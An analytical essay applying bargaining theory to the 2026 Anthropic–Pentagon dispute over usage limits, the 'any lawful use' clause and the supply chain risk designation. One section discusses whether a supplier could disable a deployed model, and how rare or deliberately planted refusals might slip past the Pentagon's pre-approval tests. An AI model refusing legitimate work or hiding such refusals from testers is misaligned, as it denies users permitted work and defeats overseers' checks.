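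Aircraft parts are a clearer case of a supplier charging for dependence. TransDigm makes spare parts for military aircraft and is often the only manufacturer. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed 47 of its parts and judged that it had earned excess profit on 46 of them, counting anything above 15 percent as excess. The government had paid $26.2 million for the 46 parts, of which $16.1 million was excess. Profit on some contracts exceeded 4,000 percent. A second audit in 2021 found at least $20.8 million more in excess profit on other purchases. TransDigm disputed the auditors' methods but refunded the $16.1 million after a congressional hearing.

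TransDigm did not need to break any rules, because most of the purchases were too small for the law to require certified cost data, and the company usually declined to provide cost figures when officials asked. An air force that has already bought the aircraft will pay almost any price for a small part that keeps it flying. The excess profit is only a rough measure of hold-up, because the auditors' 15 percent benchmark is not what a competitor would have charged. But a profit of 4,000 percent would not look competitive against any reasonable benchmark.

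A frontier AI developer would find this harder to do. The market for a part on an ageing aircraft may be too small to attract a second manufacturer, whereas AI developers compete for far larger markets and tend to catch up with one another within months. The danger is greater if the Pentagon builds a model into a weapon, certifies the two together and keeps them for decades, because the model would then be more like a spare part.

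### The government's hold on the supplier

Anthropic had also made investments that were of little use to customers such as banks or hospitals. It spent 18 months getting its top secret clearances, and it trained Claude Gov to work with classified material, which the commercial version may refuse to handle. Both investments remain useful to other federal agencies, so losing the Pentagon alone would not have made them worthless, but President Trump's order to every agency threatened to.

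The timing of the Pentagon's new demand resembles hold-up. The restrictions had been in place for about two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In September 2025, the Pentagon insisted on removing them, after Anthropic had obtained its clearances and two months after it signed the $200 million agreement. A supplier that had foreseen this might have spent less on serving the military.

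A change of policy explains the Pentagon's demand better than an attempt to exploit Anthropic's sunk costs. The demand arose in talks about GenAI.mil, a new use of Claude that the earlier contracts did not cover, and Hegseth soon made the same demand of every AI supplier, including those that had invested little in classified work. A buyer trying to exploit sunk costs would have pushed hardest on the suppliers that had invested the most. The Pentagon also depended on Anthropic more by then than when it accepted the restrictions, so it was a poor time to start a dispute for tactical reasons.

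Anthropic's investment in Claude Gov gave the Pentagon little power over the company. Claude Gov shares most of its development with the models Anthropic sells to everyone else, so the part of the investment that only governments could use was probably small compared with the company's revenue. Anthropic gave up the contract rather than drop its two limits. A smaller company that had built its whole business around military clearances might not have been able to do the same.

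The effect on other suppliers could be larger. TechNet and the other associations warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk. The associations were arguing for one side in a lawsuit, and eight firms had signed up for classified work by May, so suppliers were not generally abandoning government work. But the underinvestment that the theory predicts would be hard to see from outside, because a company can sign the contract and still assign its best engineers to something else.

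### The obsolescing bargain

Governments have long made new demands of foreign investors once the investment is sunk. Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A country that wants a mine but lacks the money and skill to dig one has to offer a foreign company generous terms. Once the mine is producing, the company cannot take it away. The risk that justified those terms has passed, local people have learned to run the mine, and the government asks for more.

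Chile's copper industry is the standard example. American companies developed its largest mines in the early twentieth century. The government later raised the companies' taxes, bought majority stakes in the mines from the late 1960s and nationalised them in 1971. A company in this position has little leverage, because its only real threat is to stop investing, and it has already made its most valuable investments.

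An installed AI model is a little like a mine, because the developer has already done the hard work and the customer has the result on its own computers. But the developer keeps its staff, its computing power and its ability to train a successor, which are most of what makes it valuable. Stephen Kobrin tested Vernon's idea on manufacturing in a 1987 study and did not find the built-in decline in the investor's position that is typical of mining. Where technology changes quickly, the host country keeps needing the next version. AI is an extreme case of this, so the developer should quickly lose bargaining power over a particular model, but should be able to negotiate afresh over its successor.

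### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Michael's fear of losing Claude mid-operation matters for bargaining because a supplier that can disable a product during a battle can demand almost anything. In April 2026, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court hearing the case, told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

Anthropic answered that it could influence its models only before the military put them to use. The evidence in the district court supports this. Anthropic cannot access an installed copy of Claude, and the copy does not change by itself. Each new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon decides when that happens.

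This account came from Anthropic's own executives, who had an obvious interest in giving it. But the government had a strong reason to contradict them and did not. It had said it was checking its existing Anthropic software for tampering but never told the court that it had found any.

The result depends on where the model runs. In June, Anthropic turned off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users at once, but it could not have turned off a copy sealed inside a military network. If the classified work that moved from Claude to ChatGPT runs in the cloud behind OpenAI's own filters, the Pentagon has replaced a supplier that could not interfere during an operation with one that might be able to.

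In September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit emphasized a different issue, the refusals trained into a model before delivery. It noted that Anthropic blocks some tasks outright, such as making biological weapons, and also trains Claude on general principles, including respect for privacy and political freedom. A buyer can read a list of banned tasks but will find it much harder to predict how a model will apply a general principle to an unusual order. At the hearing in May, Judge Katsas had said that the model might not do what the government wanted and was "still unpredictable," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

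The Pentagon can test for this before it approves a model. It and the cloud companies give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of people and other models. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests, and the district court saw no evidence that they were inadequate. The tests should catch a model that regularly refuses to discuss targets, but rare refusals are harder to find. If a model wrongly refuses one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 90 percent chance of finding no wrongful refusals, while a force that makes 10,000 requests a day will get about one a day.

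The fear of a refusal therefore had some technical basis, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded in the district court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic. An accidental refusal also gives a supplier no bargaining power. To use refusals as a threat, Anthropic would have had to plant them in advance, get them past the Pentagon's tests and then wait for a battle it could not observe.

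### Leverage from the next model

If Anthropic cannot take back the model it has delivered, its remaining leverage comes mostly from what it has yet to deliver, mainly the next model but also help with fixing unwanted refusals.

Suppose the new model is worth 100 to the government and costs 20 to supply, as before, but the government already has an older one worth 60 that it can keep using for free during the talks. The new model improves on it by 40, so the surplus is 20 and the price is 30. If the older model's value has fallen to 30 by the time they negotiate, the surplus is 50 and the price rises to 45. If the government had no older model, the price would be 60. The supplier can therefore charge more as its last model loses value, provided that it keeps releasing better ones and nobody else does.

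Anthropic could make little use of the Pentagon's dependence in February, partly because the Pentagon had a working copy of Claude and could wait for replacements. Anthropic had more to bargain with when it dealt with the NSA in the spring, because no installed copy of Claude could match its new model, Mythos. The two customers differed in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Hegseth's policy of getting every new model within 30 days of release also exposes the military to new demands, because suppliers can bargain again with each release. They would find it hard to extract new terms from a military that was content with last year's model.

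### Protecting both sides

The traditional protection against new demands is a long contract. In a 1987 study of contracts between American coal mines and power stations, Paul Joskow found that contracts lasted longer where the two sides had invested more in trading with each other, as when a power station stood next to the mine. Coal changes little over 20 years, but a 20-year contract for an AI model would tie the government to a company that might fall behind.

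A contract could instead promise the supplier's future models on the same terms. This would protect the government where it is most exposed, but the supplier might reasonably want the right to reconsider, because it would be agreeing to uses of a product that does not yet exist. Such a promise would have extended Anthropic's 2024 terms to Mythos, and few people had in mind a model with its ability to break into computer systems when the company wrote those terms.

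Another option is escrow, in which a third party keeps the software and whatever is needed to maintain it, and releases them to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops its support. The Pentagon already had a working copy of Claude, so escrow would help mainly by letting it improve the model without Anthropic. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the Pentagon needs rights to modify AI systems, both to deal with new threats and to stop new training data from making them worse. But a customer with the right to retrain a model could train out its refusals, so a supplier that cares about usage limits would probably resist granting that right. A frontier model's weights would also attract thieves, and the copy in escrow would be out of date within a year or two.

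The Pentagon has chosen to rely on several suppliers. In the example, the switching cost of 20 raised the price by 15, so the government should be willing to spend up to 15 on keeping a second model ready to use. Cutting the switching cost from 20 to 15 would not lower the price, because the rival offer would then be worth 40, which the government gets anyway. Each further reduction of 1 would lower the price by 1. A second model under contract that has never run on Maven may therefore be worth very little in a negotiation.

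Suppliers sometimes want to be replaceable. Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini showed in 1988 that a monopolist can gain by inviting in a competitor, because customers are more willing to commit when they know they can leave. Intel did something similar in the early 1980s, licensing its processor designs to AMD when IBM wanted a second source for its personal computers. Amodei's offer to help the Pentagon move to another vendor gave a similar reassurance, but it would have done more good before the Pentagon became dependent than during a dispute.

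Having several suppliers protects the government because it can drop any one of them more easily, but it also makes each supplier warier of spending money on versions that only the government can use. In the earlier case with an 80 percent chance of a rival, the firm expected to lose 2 and refused to invest. If the government pays 3 of the 30 in advance, the firm expects to gain 1 and invests, and the government still expects to be 5 better off than if the firm had stayed out. The government has to pay in advance because a promise to pay later could also be renegotiated.

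## How does being a large or sole buyer strengthen the government?

A government can keep several AI suppliers interested because it buys so much. For a few products, such as a model adapted to classified material, it is also the only customer. A supplier cannot sell such a product to anyone else, so it has less reason to hold out for good terms. But frontier AI developers can also sell most of their products to banks, hospitals and software firms, and in that market even the Pentagon is a small customer.

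### Monopsony and countervailing power

A market with only one buyer is a monopsony, a term Joan Robinson brought into economics in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933). Suppose a government is the only buyer of translations from a rare language. One translator will work for $1 an hour, the next wants $2, the next $3 and so on, and everyone gets the same rate. An hour of translation is worth $10 to the government. If it had to compete with similar buyers, the rate would rise to $10 and ten translators would work. As the only buyer, it does best by offering $5 and hiring five, because hiring a sixth would mean paying all six $6. The government then gains $25 an hour instead of nothing, while the translators' total gain falls from $45 to $10 and five of the ten have no work.

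Frontier AI has too few sellers for this model to fit well. John Kenneth Galbraith's *American Capitalism* (1952) is closer, because it deals with large buyers facing large sellers. Galbraith argued that power on one side of a market encourages "countervailing power" on the other. The retailer Sears, for example, was such an important customer that it bought Goodyear's tyres for 29 to 40 percent less than the going price. George Stigler objected that two giants might share the profits between them, with no benefit to the public. This objection is weaker when the buyer is a government, since its savings belong to taxpayers.

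Size alone may give a buyer little bargaining power. In *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals* (2010), Sara Fisher Ellison and Christopher Snyder compared what American pharmacies and hospitals paid for antibiotics. Large pharmacy chains got a modest discount on drugs that several companies made, but none on drugs with a single maker. Hospitals got much bigger discounts than pharmacies, apparently because a hospital can leave a drug off its approved list and use a similar one.

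The Pentagon was already a huge customer when it accepted Anthropic's limits on Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) notes that Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud until shortly before the two broke with each other. The break came on the day OpenAI agreed to supply a system for that cloud too. Hegseth's new policy partly explains why the Pentagon stopped accepting the limits, but its size as a customer had not been enough to remove them before.

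### What a sole buyer can and cannot do

Defence is the standard example of a market with one buyer. In *Economic Incentives and the Defense Procurement Process* (1994), William Rogerson explained that it works differently from most markets because weapons depend heavily on research, their cost and performance are uncertain at the outset, and each unit costs less when a single factory makes many. Firms therefore compete to design a weapon, and the winner usually becomes its only producer, selling to a single customer.

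A sole buyer can do better by not using all its power. Once a firm has finished a design, the government could offer barely more than the cost of production, and the firm would have to accept. But firms that expected this would not spend their own money on good designs. Rogerson argued that the profit the Pentagon allows on production works as a prize for innovation.

In the running example, a model is worth 100 to the government and costs the firm 20 to supply, and they settle on a price of 60. If computing power is scarce and the firm could earn 50 by using it for another customer, its usual gain of 40 is no longer enough. Under the outside option principle, the government must leave the firm a gain of at least 50, so the price rises to 70. If the firm can keep serving the other customer while it negotiates, the 50 becomes part of its disagreement point and the price rises to 85.

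Suppose instead that the firm has built something only the government can use, which runs on the government's own computers. Nobody else will pay for it, so the floor of 50 disappears and the price returns to 60. It does not fall to 20, because the government still has nobody else to buy from. For that, it needs a second seller. These are the prices if the talks follow the outside option principle:

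| | One seller | Two equally good sellers |
|---|---|---|
| No other customer for the product | 60 | 20 |
| Each seller could earn 50 elsewhere | 70 | 70 |

A second seller saves the government 40 if neither firm has other customers, but nothing if both have customers waiting. Even then, having a second seller protects the government if one firm fails or leaves.

SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, has warned investors that it might put its own "orbital compute goals" (data centres in space) ahead of new government work, according to Semafor. But if computing power becomes plentiful, a developer can serve the government without turning away other customers, and its other sales no longer determine the least it will accept from the government.

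### Products with only one lawful customer

Only people with clearance may handle classified intelligence, so a version of a model built for that material has no civilian market. Foreign armies may want software that controls weapons, but an American firm generally needs a US government licence to export it, so the government also controls the firm's access to those customers.

A developer can limit its exposure to a government buyer by adapting a product it already sells. SpaceX did this with Starshield, a satellite network for national security customers. According to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026), the company used engineering from Starlink, its commercial internet network, and added functions such as target tracking and missile warning. Claude Gov is similarly based on the Claude that businesses use, so most of Anthropic's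 investment keeps its value if the government stops buying.

A firm that builds only weapons software has less bargaining power than one that also has civilian customers, because almost all its products depend on one customer's approval. If that customer demands an "any lawful use" clause, the firm would find it hard to threaten to sell to civilian buyers, such as hospitals, instead.

The federal government is a sole buyer only when its agencies act together. In May 2026, the NSA was negotiating its own terms for Claude while its parent department, the Pentagon, was replacing Claude. A supplier has several federal customers if it can deal separately with the NSA, the Energy Department and the Pentagon, but only one if the White House makes them all follow the same policy.

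### How much AI developers depend on government revenue

The Pentagon's 2025 agreement, which had a $200 million ceiling, could bring Anthropic at most about $100 million a year. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that its run-rate revenue (a year's sales projected from a recent period) had passed $5 billion by August, so the agreement was worth up to 2 percent of its revenue. By March 2026, when Bloomberg Government put annual revenue on track for almost $20 billion, the share was about half a percent. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate, it took in $200 million about every 26 hours.

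Anthropic had government customers besides the Pentagon. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who ran its public sector business, told the district court in March that the company had expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from that business in 2026. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that more than $150 million in yearly revenue depended on existing and expected Pentagon contracts. Anthropic had no reason to understate these losses, since it was asking the court to prevent them. Even so, $500 million was only about 2.5 percent of its annual revenue at the time.

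Future government sales were worth more than current ones. Ramasamy said that the annual rate of public sector revenue had quadrupled between December and January, and that Anthropic expected it to reach several billion dollars within five years. Unnamed insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that direct and indirect government contracts worth tens of billions were at stake over the coming years. But Anthropic's commercial sales were also growing, fast enough that it could lose a promising customer without shrinking. According to Quartz, its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion during the dispute.

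In the share prospectus it filed publicly in October 2026, Anthropic warned that the dispute might lead customers to delay purchases, abandon them or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, 2026). It also listed possible changes in the government's view of the company as a risk of selling to agencies (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are little guide to how likely the losses are. But they do suggest that the government's influence over Anthropic extends well beyond what it pays the company.

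SpaceX depends on the government far more. The US government provided 20.9 percent of its revenue in 2025, or about $3.9 billion, and no other customer provided more than 10 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026). The government's share was 25.2 percent in 2023. These figures include xAI and the social network X, so the government's share of revenue from rockets and satellites alone must be higher.

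If xAI refused a Pentagon demand about Grok, it could anger a customer worth billions to its parent company, SpaceX. But the government also depends on SpaceX, which launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the national security launch programme in 2025. The government would therefore find it hard to punish the rocket business over a dispute about Grok.

Google is at the other extreme. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, so $100 million a year is about 0.025 percent of its revenue. The contract is too small to make Google accept a term it strongly dislikes. If Google accepts one anyway, it probably does so more because of future business, its other dealings with Washington or agreement with the policy.

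Defence contractors, the companies that depend most on the government, also buy AI models. Lockheed Martin made 73 percent of its 2024 sales to the US government. Such a company would rather use one model for all its work than keep a second for jobs where the Pentagon rejects the first, so it may choose the model with the broadest permissions even if another is slightly better. The Pentagon's preferences therefore influence what its contractors buy as well as what it buys itself.

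Anthropic told the court that a partner had also replaced Claude with a rival model in a project for a civilian agency, the Food and Drug Administration, ending an expected $100 million or more in sales. The switch came after President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude, so it is evidence of both official exclusion and a contractor's ordinary wish to please its customer.

### Paying for a second source

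By the late 1970s, the US Air Force relied on one company, Pratt & Whitney, for the engines of both its newest fighters, the F-15 and F-16. The engines stalled too often and wore out too soon, and the two sides argued over who should pay to fix them. In 1979 the Air Force and Navy gave General Electric about $80 million to develop a fighter engine from one it had designed for a bomber. In February 1984, the Air Force split its next order, buying 120 engines from General Electric and 40 from Pratt & Whitney.

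By then, Pratt & Whitney had improved its engine and its warranty offer because it saw it might lose the business. The Air Force kept dividing its orders in later years, which gave both companies a reason to go on improving. It also adapted the F-16's engine bay to take either company's engine.

The running example shows why the military had to pay for the competitor. Suppose a second firm needs to spend 30 on a classified version that nobody else will buy. Competition would then push the price down to 20, which covers only the cost of supply. The firm would never recover its 30, so it would not enter on its own. But the lower price saves the government 40, so the government would still come out 10 ahead if it paid the whole 30.

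A second supplier can also cost more than it saves. In 2011 the Pentagon cancelled an alternative engine for the F-35 fighter after spending about $3 billion on it, because officials doubted that competition would save enough to cover the cost of finishing it.

Second sources should be cheaper in AI because commercial customers pay for most of the development. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought access to AI from four developers for a total of at most $800 million, less than a third of what it spent on the cancelled engine. But it left its classified work with Anthropic. In June 2026 it said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune (2026). The Air Force had gone further in 1984 by giving both engine makers real orders.

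### Buying at token prices

The General Services Administration has used the government's size to get very low prices for civilian agencies. Negotiating on behalf of all of them, it secured the $1 offers from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2025. Google soon offered Gemini for 47 cents an agency, and xAI then offered Grok for 42 cents.

These prices could not have covered the cost of running the models. The companies were competing to become an early supplier to an employer of more than two million civilians, many of whom had never used such a tool at work. As a rough guide to what that position is worth, the government in the earlier example of switching costs pays 15 more later because leaving would be costly, so two equal firms competing for the first contract should each be willing to lose up to 15 on it. Both the later gain and the opening discount increase with the size of the customer.

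The government will therefore repay part of the discount by overpaying later, unless agencies can still leave when the offer ends. An agency that spends the first year building its work around one model may lose what it saved to a higher price at renewal.

A token price also makes disputes over usage terms harder to settle. In an earlier example, the firm kept a restriction by charging 13 less. At $1 a year it can't offer a further discount, so one side has to give way on the restriction itself. Threatening to withhold the dollar won't make the firm give way, so the government's real threat is to end the firm's hopes of later business.

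### One clause for every supplier

In January 2026, Hegseth used the Pentagon's buying power to negotiate usage terms. Under his "any lawful use" policy, he demanded the clause from every AI supplier, including those unlikely to agree. In March, the General Services Administration drafted a similar rule for civilian contracts that would have suppliers grant the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems for any lawful purpose.

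A general rule helps a negotiator by removing the power to make exceptions. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that someone with binding instructions can be harder to sway than someone free to compromise. Michael could tell Amodei that the demand came from the Secretary and that every other developer faced it too. To avoid the demand, Anthropic then had to get a government policy changed, which is harder than persuading one official that its case was special.

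The rule also gives the government more reason to refuse one supplier a concession, because, as in the earlier example, the others can ask for the same. When Sam Altman announced OpenAI's deal in February, he said the company was asking the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI developers.

But exceptions can weaken such a rule just as quickly. If other companies signed agreements like the NSA's, as the White House wanted, the exception would become the new standard for intelligence work. OpenAI's surveillance clause was a smaller departure because it kept the broad permission and added a limit to it.

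If the government made the same demand of every supplier, they could refuse it together. If all the frontier developers insisted on a ban, the Pentagon would have no better supplier to turn to. But each developer would be tempted to sign while the others held out, and OpenAI did sign when Anthropic refused.

Antitrust law is another obstacle to a joint refusal. In 1983 a group of Washington lawyers who defended poor people stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees, and the city soon gave in. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that they had illegally fixed prices, even though they argued that better pay would mean better defence for their clients. Courts might treat a joint refusal over surveillance differently if it involved no demand about price, but a company's lawyers would hesitate to test this.

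### Cities and councils

Small public buyers tend to have less bargaining power. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not build AI tools themselves. Some vendors had refused to say how accurate their systems were for different groups of people, or whether they would train models on the city's data. Others would not let cities turn off new AI features in software the cities already used. One contract limited a city to five phone calls for support.

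Low prices made the problem worse, because city employees can often buy a cheap tool without a formal competition or a negotiated contract, and the city then accepts the vendor's standard terms. The federal government got its $1 prices through a central office that could also discuss conditions. A city employee who signs up for a free chatbot doesn't discuss conditions with the vendor, even if the tool will handle residents' private information.

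*Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) reports similar difficulties among British councils, based on 17 interviews across the UK public sector in mid-2025. One participant said that councils were "sort of at the mercy of vendors", who might not act on requests for changes in good time. Another complained that the specialist market had very few providers, and that they added their own AI to existing products and then charged for it. Microsoft had won more than £1 billion in contracts since 2018, nearly three times as much as Palantir, the next largest supplier.

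The British public sector as a whole is a large customer, but that does little to help a council that buys alone. Both studies relied on small groups of people recruited largely through professional contacts, and neither included interviews with the vendors. They are good evidence of how weak these buyers feel, but they don't show how much better a larger buyer would have done.

Some cities did have leverage. Johnson and colleagues describe an IT director whose city required a review of every AI purchase. When a vendor refused to share basic information about its model's performance, calling it "proprietary", she cancelled the purchase. Her city was not especially large, but she had the authority to enforce the requirement. In cities where reviewers could only advise, purchases often went ahead despite similar refusals. A rule like this can protect a small buyer from a bad deal, although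 the vendor may decide that losing one city is cheaper than changing its product.

Cities have also begun to work together, as Galbraith would have expected. The GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments, publishes a standard list of questions for AI vendors and a set of contract terms that cities can adopt. A vendor that ignores one city's questions may prepare answers if dozens of cities ask the same ones. But while the Pentagon can order its offices to use one clause, most of the cities in the study planned to pick the terms they liked rather than adopt the whole set, which weakens their bargaining power as a group.

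### When a large buyer asks for too much

A sole buyer of translations pays a lower rate, but fewer translators work for that rate. A government that presses its AI suppliers too hard may likewise find fewer of them willing to work for it, or get less effort from those that stay.

Suppose the firm could earn 50 elsewhere and, as before, values a restriction at 16. At a price of 60, the firm gains 40 from the sale and 16 from keeping the restriction, for a total of 56, so it prefers the government's contract. If the government insists on removing the restriction but still pays 60, the firm gains only 40 and leaves. The government would have to pay 70 to keep it. An official with a fixed budget may therefore lose the supplier by insisting on a clause that the official believed would cost nothing.

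In 2011 Boeing won a Pentagon contract to develop the KC-46 refuelling aircraft at a fixed price, which made it responsible for most cost overruns. It lost more than $7 billion on the programme. The Pentagon got a very good price, but Boeing's executives later told investors that they did not intend to sign more fixed-price development contracts. Boeing had a large defence business to protect, so it kept selling to the military but became more selective about contracts. An AI developer that gets 2 or 3 percent of its revenue from governments can leave more easily.

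Bowne, who surveyed and interviewed people at AI firms before the Anthropic dispute, considered the Pentagon's contracting rules among the biggest obstacles to working with it. The firms preferred contracts they could negotiate and adjust as the work went on, and a compulsory clause takes away some of that freedom. Experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in February that other leading firms might conclude they could lose control of their inventions by working for the Pentagon.

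Venture capitalists long avoided most technology start-ups that worked closely with the government because they thought politics and procurement made the business too volatile, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). Many had changed their minds in the past few years. If they began avoiding these companies again, the Pentagon would lose start-ups too new to be on any list of its suppliers.

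Closeness to the government can also put off other customers. SpaceX warned investors that foreign governments and businesses might hesitate to buy from it if they thought it was too close to Washington or the armed forces, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). For a developer with mostly commercial sales, that risk is a cost of supplying the Pentagon. If foreign customers worth 10 would leave over an "any lawful use" clause, the developer would need to be paid at least 10 more to accept the clause.

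So far the "any lawful use" policy has not left the Pentagon short of suppliers. But the firms most likely to stay under harsher terms are those that depend most on government money or object least to how their models would be used, and these firms will not always have the best models.

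## What changes when the buyer can also punish a refusal?

If a supplier refuses an ordinary buyer's terms, the buyer can stop buying, but the supplier keeps its other customers. A government also issues licences, enforces security laws and decides what its contractors may use, so it can leave a supplier worse off than if the two had never done business. This gives the supplier another reason to accept terms it dislikes, although punishing it may hurt the government too.

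### Threats and the disagreement point

Nash's earlier bargaining model took the disagreement point as given. In his *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), each side first chooses and announces what it will do if they fail to agree. These threats set the disagreement point, and the two sides then divide the gains from agreeing.

In the running example, a model is worth 100 to the government and costs the firm 20 to supply, so they settle on a price of 60 and each gains 40. Suppose the government can now punish the firm if there is no deal. The punishment would cost the firm D, for instance in lost customers, and cost the government C, perhaps because it loses a product it relies on. A deal then gains them 80 + C + D between them, and each gets half of that on top of its own disagreement point. For the government this comes to:

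−C + (80 + C + D)/2 = 40 + (D − C)/2

If D is 60 and C is 10, the government gets 65 and the firm gets 15, at a price of 35. The threat saves the government 25 even though the government never carries it out. If the government depends on the firm so heavily that C is 70, it gets only 35 by threatening, less than the 40 it would get without the threat, so in Nash's model it doesn't threaten. A pivotal supplier therefore has some protection, because punishing it also hurts the government.

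A large enough threat can push the price below cost. If D is 120 and C is 10, the price is 5 and the firm loses 15 on the sale, which it accepts because refusing would cost it 120. Other customers also protect the firm less when the government can punish it for refusing. A firm that could earn 50 elsewhere would normally insist on at least that much from the government, but if the government can still impose a punishment of 60 after the firm leaves, leaving is worth −10.

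Punishment can also decide whether a usage restriction survives. In the earlier standoff over a ban, with the price fixed at 40, the government gained 50 and the firm 20 if the ban stayed, compared with 60 and 9 if it was dropped. The two sides settle on the version with the larger product of gains, so the ban stayed. If a breakdown would also trigger a punishment that costs the firm 60 and the government 10, avoiding one adds those amounts to their gains. The products are then 60 × 80 = 4,800 with the ban and 70 × 69 = 4,830 without it, so the firm narrowly gives in. The table also includes a case in which punishment costs the firm only 20, perhaps because a court blocks most of it.

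| Cost of punishment to firm / government | Government's share | Price, if it can adjust | Ban, if the price is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 40 | 60 | Stays |
| 60 / 10 | 65 | 35 | Goes |
| 60 / 70 | 35 | 65 | Stays |
| 20 / 10 | 45 | 55 | Stays |

The firm can also threaten to sue the government, criticise it in public, or refuse to help it move to another supplier. If carrying out these threats would leave the government another 20 worse off and the firm another 5 worse off, the government's share falls from 65 to 57.5. Amodei gave up the last of these threats when he offered to help the Pentagon switch. Anthropic did sue, and its supporters filed fifteen briefs, including one from 149 former judges, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

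The effect of a punishment also depends on when it applies. Under the outside option principle, a penalty for leaving the talks may have no effect on a firm that doesn't want to leave. It affects the terms if it begins while the two sides are still negotiating, or if something forces the talks to end. Hegseth's February 27 deadline was meant to force them to end, so the firm would face the penalty if it hadn't agreed by then, even if it never chose to leave.

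### Would the government carry out its threat?

Nash assumed that both sides must carry out their threats if the talks fail, though he recognised that people usually would not want to, since carrying out a threat that has already failed may bring only costs. In the example, punishing a firm that has already refused costs the government 10 and gains it nothing from that firm. If the firm sees only a 50 percent chance of punishment, the costs to both sides count for half as much, and the government gets 52.5 instead of 65.

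In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling distinguished a threat, which its maker would rather not carry out, from a warning about something its maker would do anyway. By that test, Hegseth's remark that he could buy from other vendors was a warning. The designation was closer to a threat, because it would make it harder for the military to use a model it relied on. Schelling advised making a threat believable by arranging things so that backing down would be worse for its maker than carrying it out. A public deadline does this, because other suppliers notice if the government lets it pass without acting.

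Public red lines did the same for Anthropic. After Amodei's essay in January and his statement on February 26, the company could not have dropped its two limits without embarrassing itself in front of its employees and customers. Its legal form may have helped a little, though probably less than Amodei's public statements did. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. But they have wide discretion over how to do this, and could have argued that avoiding a ruinous punishment served the purpose better.

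*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Vincent Crawford, 1982) models how two sides can fail to reach a deal when both commit themselves. Each side tries to commit to a demand without knowing whether it will be able to back down later. Each may have good reason to try, but if both succeed, they are stuck. Crawford's model fits the events of late February better than Nash's, in which the two sides always agree and nobody has to carry out a threat.

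The Pentagon also had a reason to punish Anthropic after the refusal, because it was negotiating with other suppliers. In the earlier example, the government loses 10 for each developer that copies a restriction, so it loses 30 if three others do. If the government loses 10 by punishing the first firm, the punishment is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance that the others accept the clause by more than about 33 percentage points. If the government loses 70 by punishing the firm, deterring the other three cannot justify it.

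In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), Reinhard Selten found a problem with this reasoning. A chain with shops in 20 towns threatens a price war against any local rival that opens. In the last town it has nobody left to deter, so it has no reason to fight. The rival in the 19th town knows that a fight there wouldn't change what happens in the last town, so it isn't afraid either, and so on back to the first town. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that deterrence can work if rivals have even a small suspicion that the chain likes to fight. A supplier that read Hegseth's post of February 27, which used the words "arrogance and betrayal", could easily suspect something similar of him.

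The government carried out only some of its threats. It designated Anthropic, but never invoked the Defense Production Act and later stopped defending the broadest part of Hegseth's order. Nash's assumption was therefore partly right, and a supplier could reasonably have expected less than the full punishment.

Anthropic still refused. In the fixed-price example, a firm facing certain punishment would have to value the ban at more than 80, instead of 11, to turn down an ultimatum. Anthropic may have valued its limits that highly, or it may have expected the courts to block most of the punishment. Its public reasons support the first explanation, but it sued on March 9, only ten days after the deadline, so it probably had both in mind.

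### The supply chain risk designation

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws at once. Both let him exclude a supplier from Pentagon systems, but they define the risk differently and send challenges to different courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence bill drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
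| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also covers someone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court that ruled | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result in 2026 | Set aside on August 27 | Upheld on September 25 |

The government made its threat harder to escape by using two laws, because Anthropic had to win in both courts. After winning only in San Francisco, Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, as Michael confirmed in the September post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

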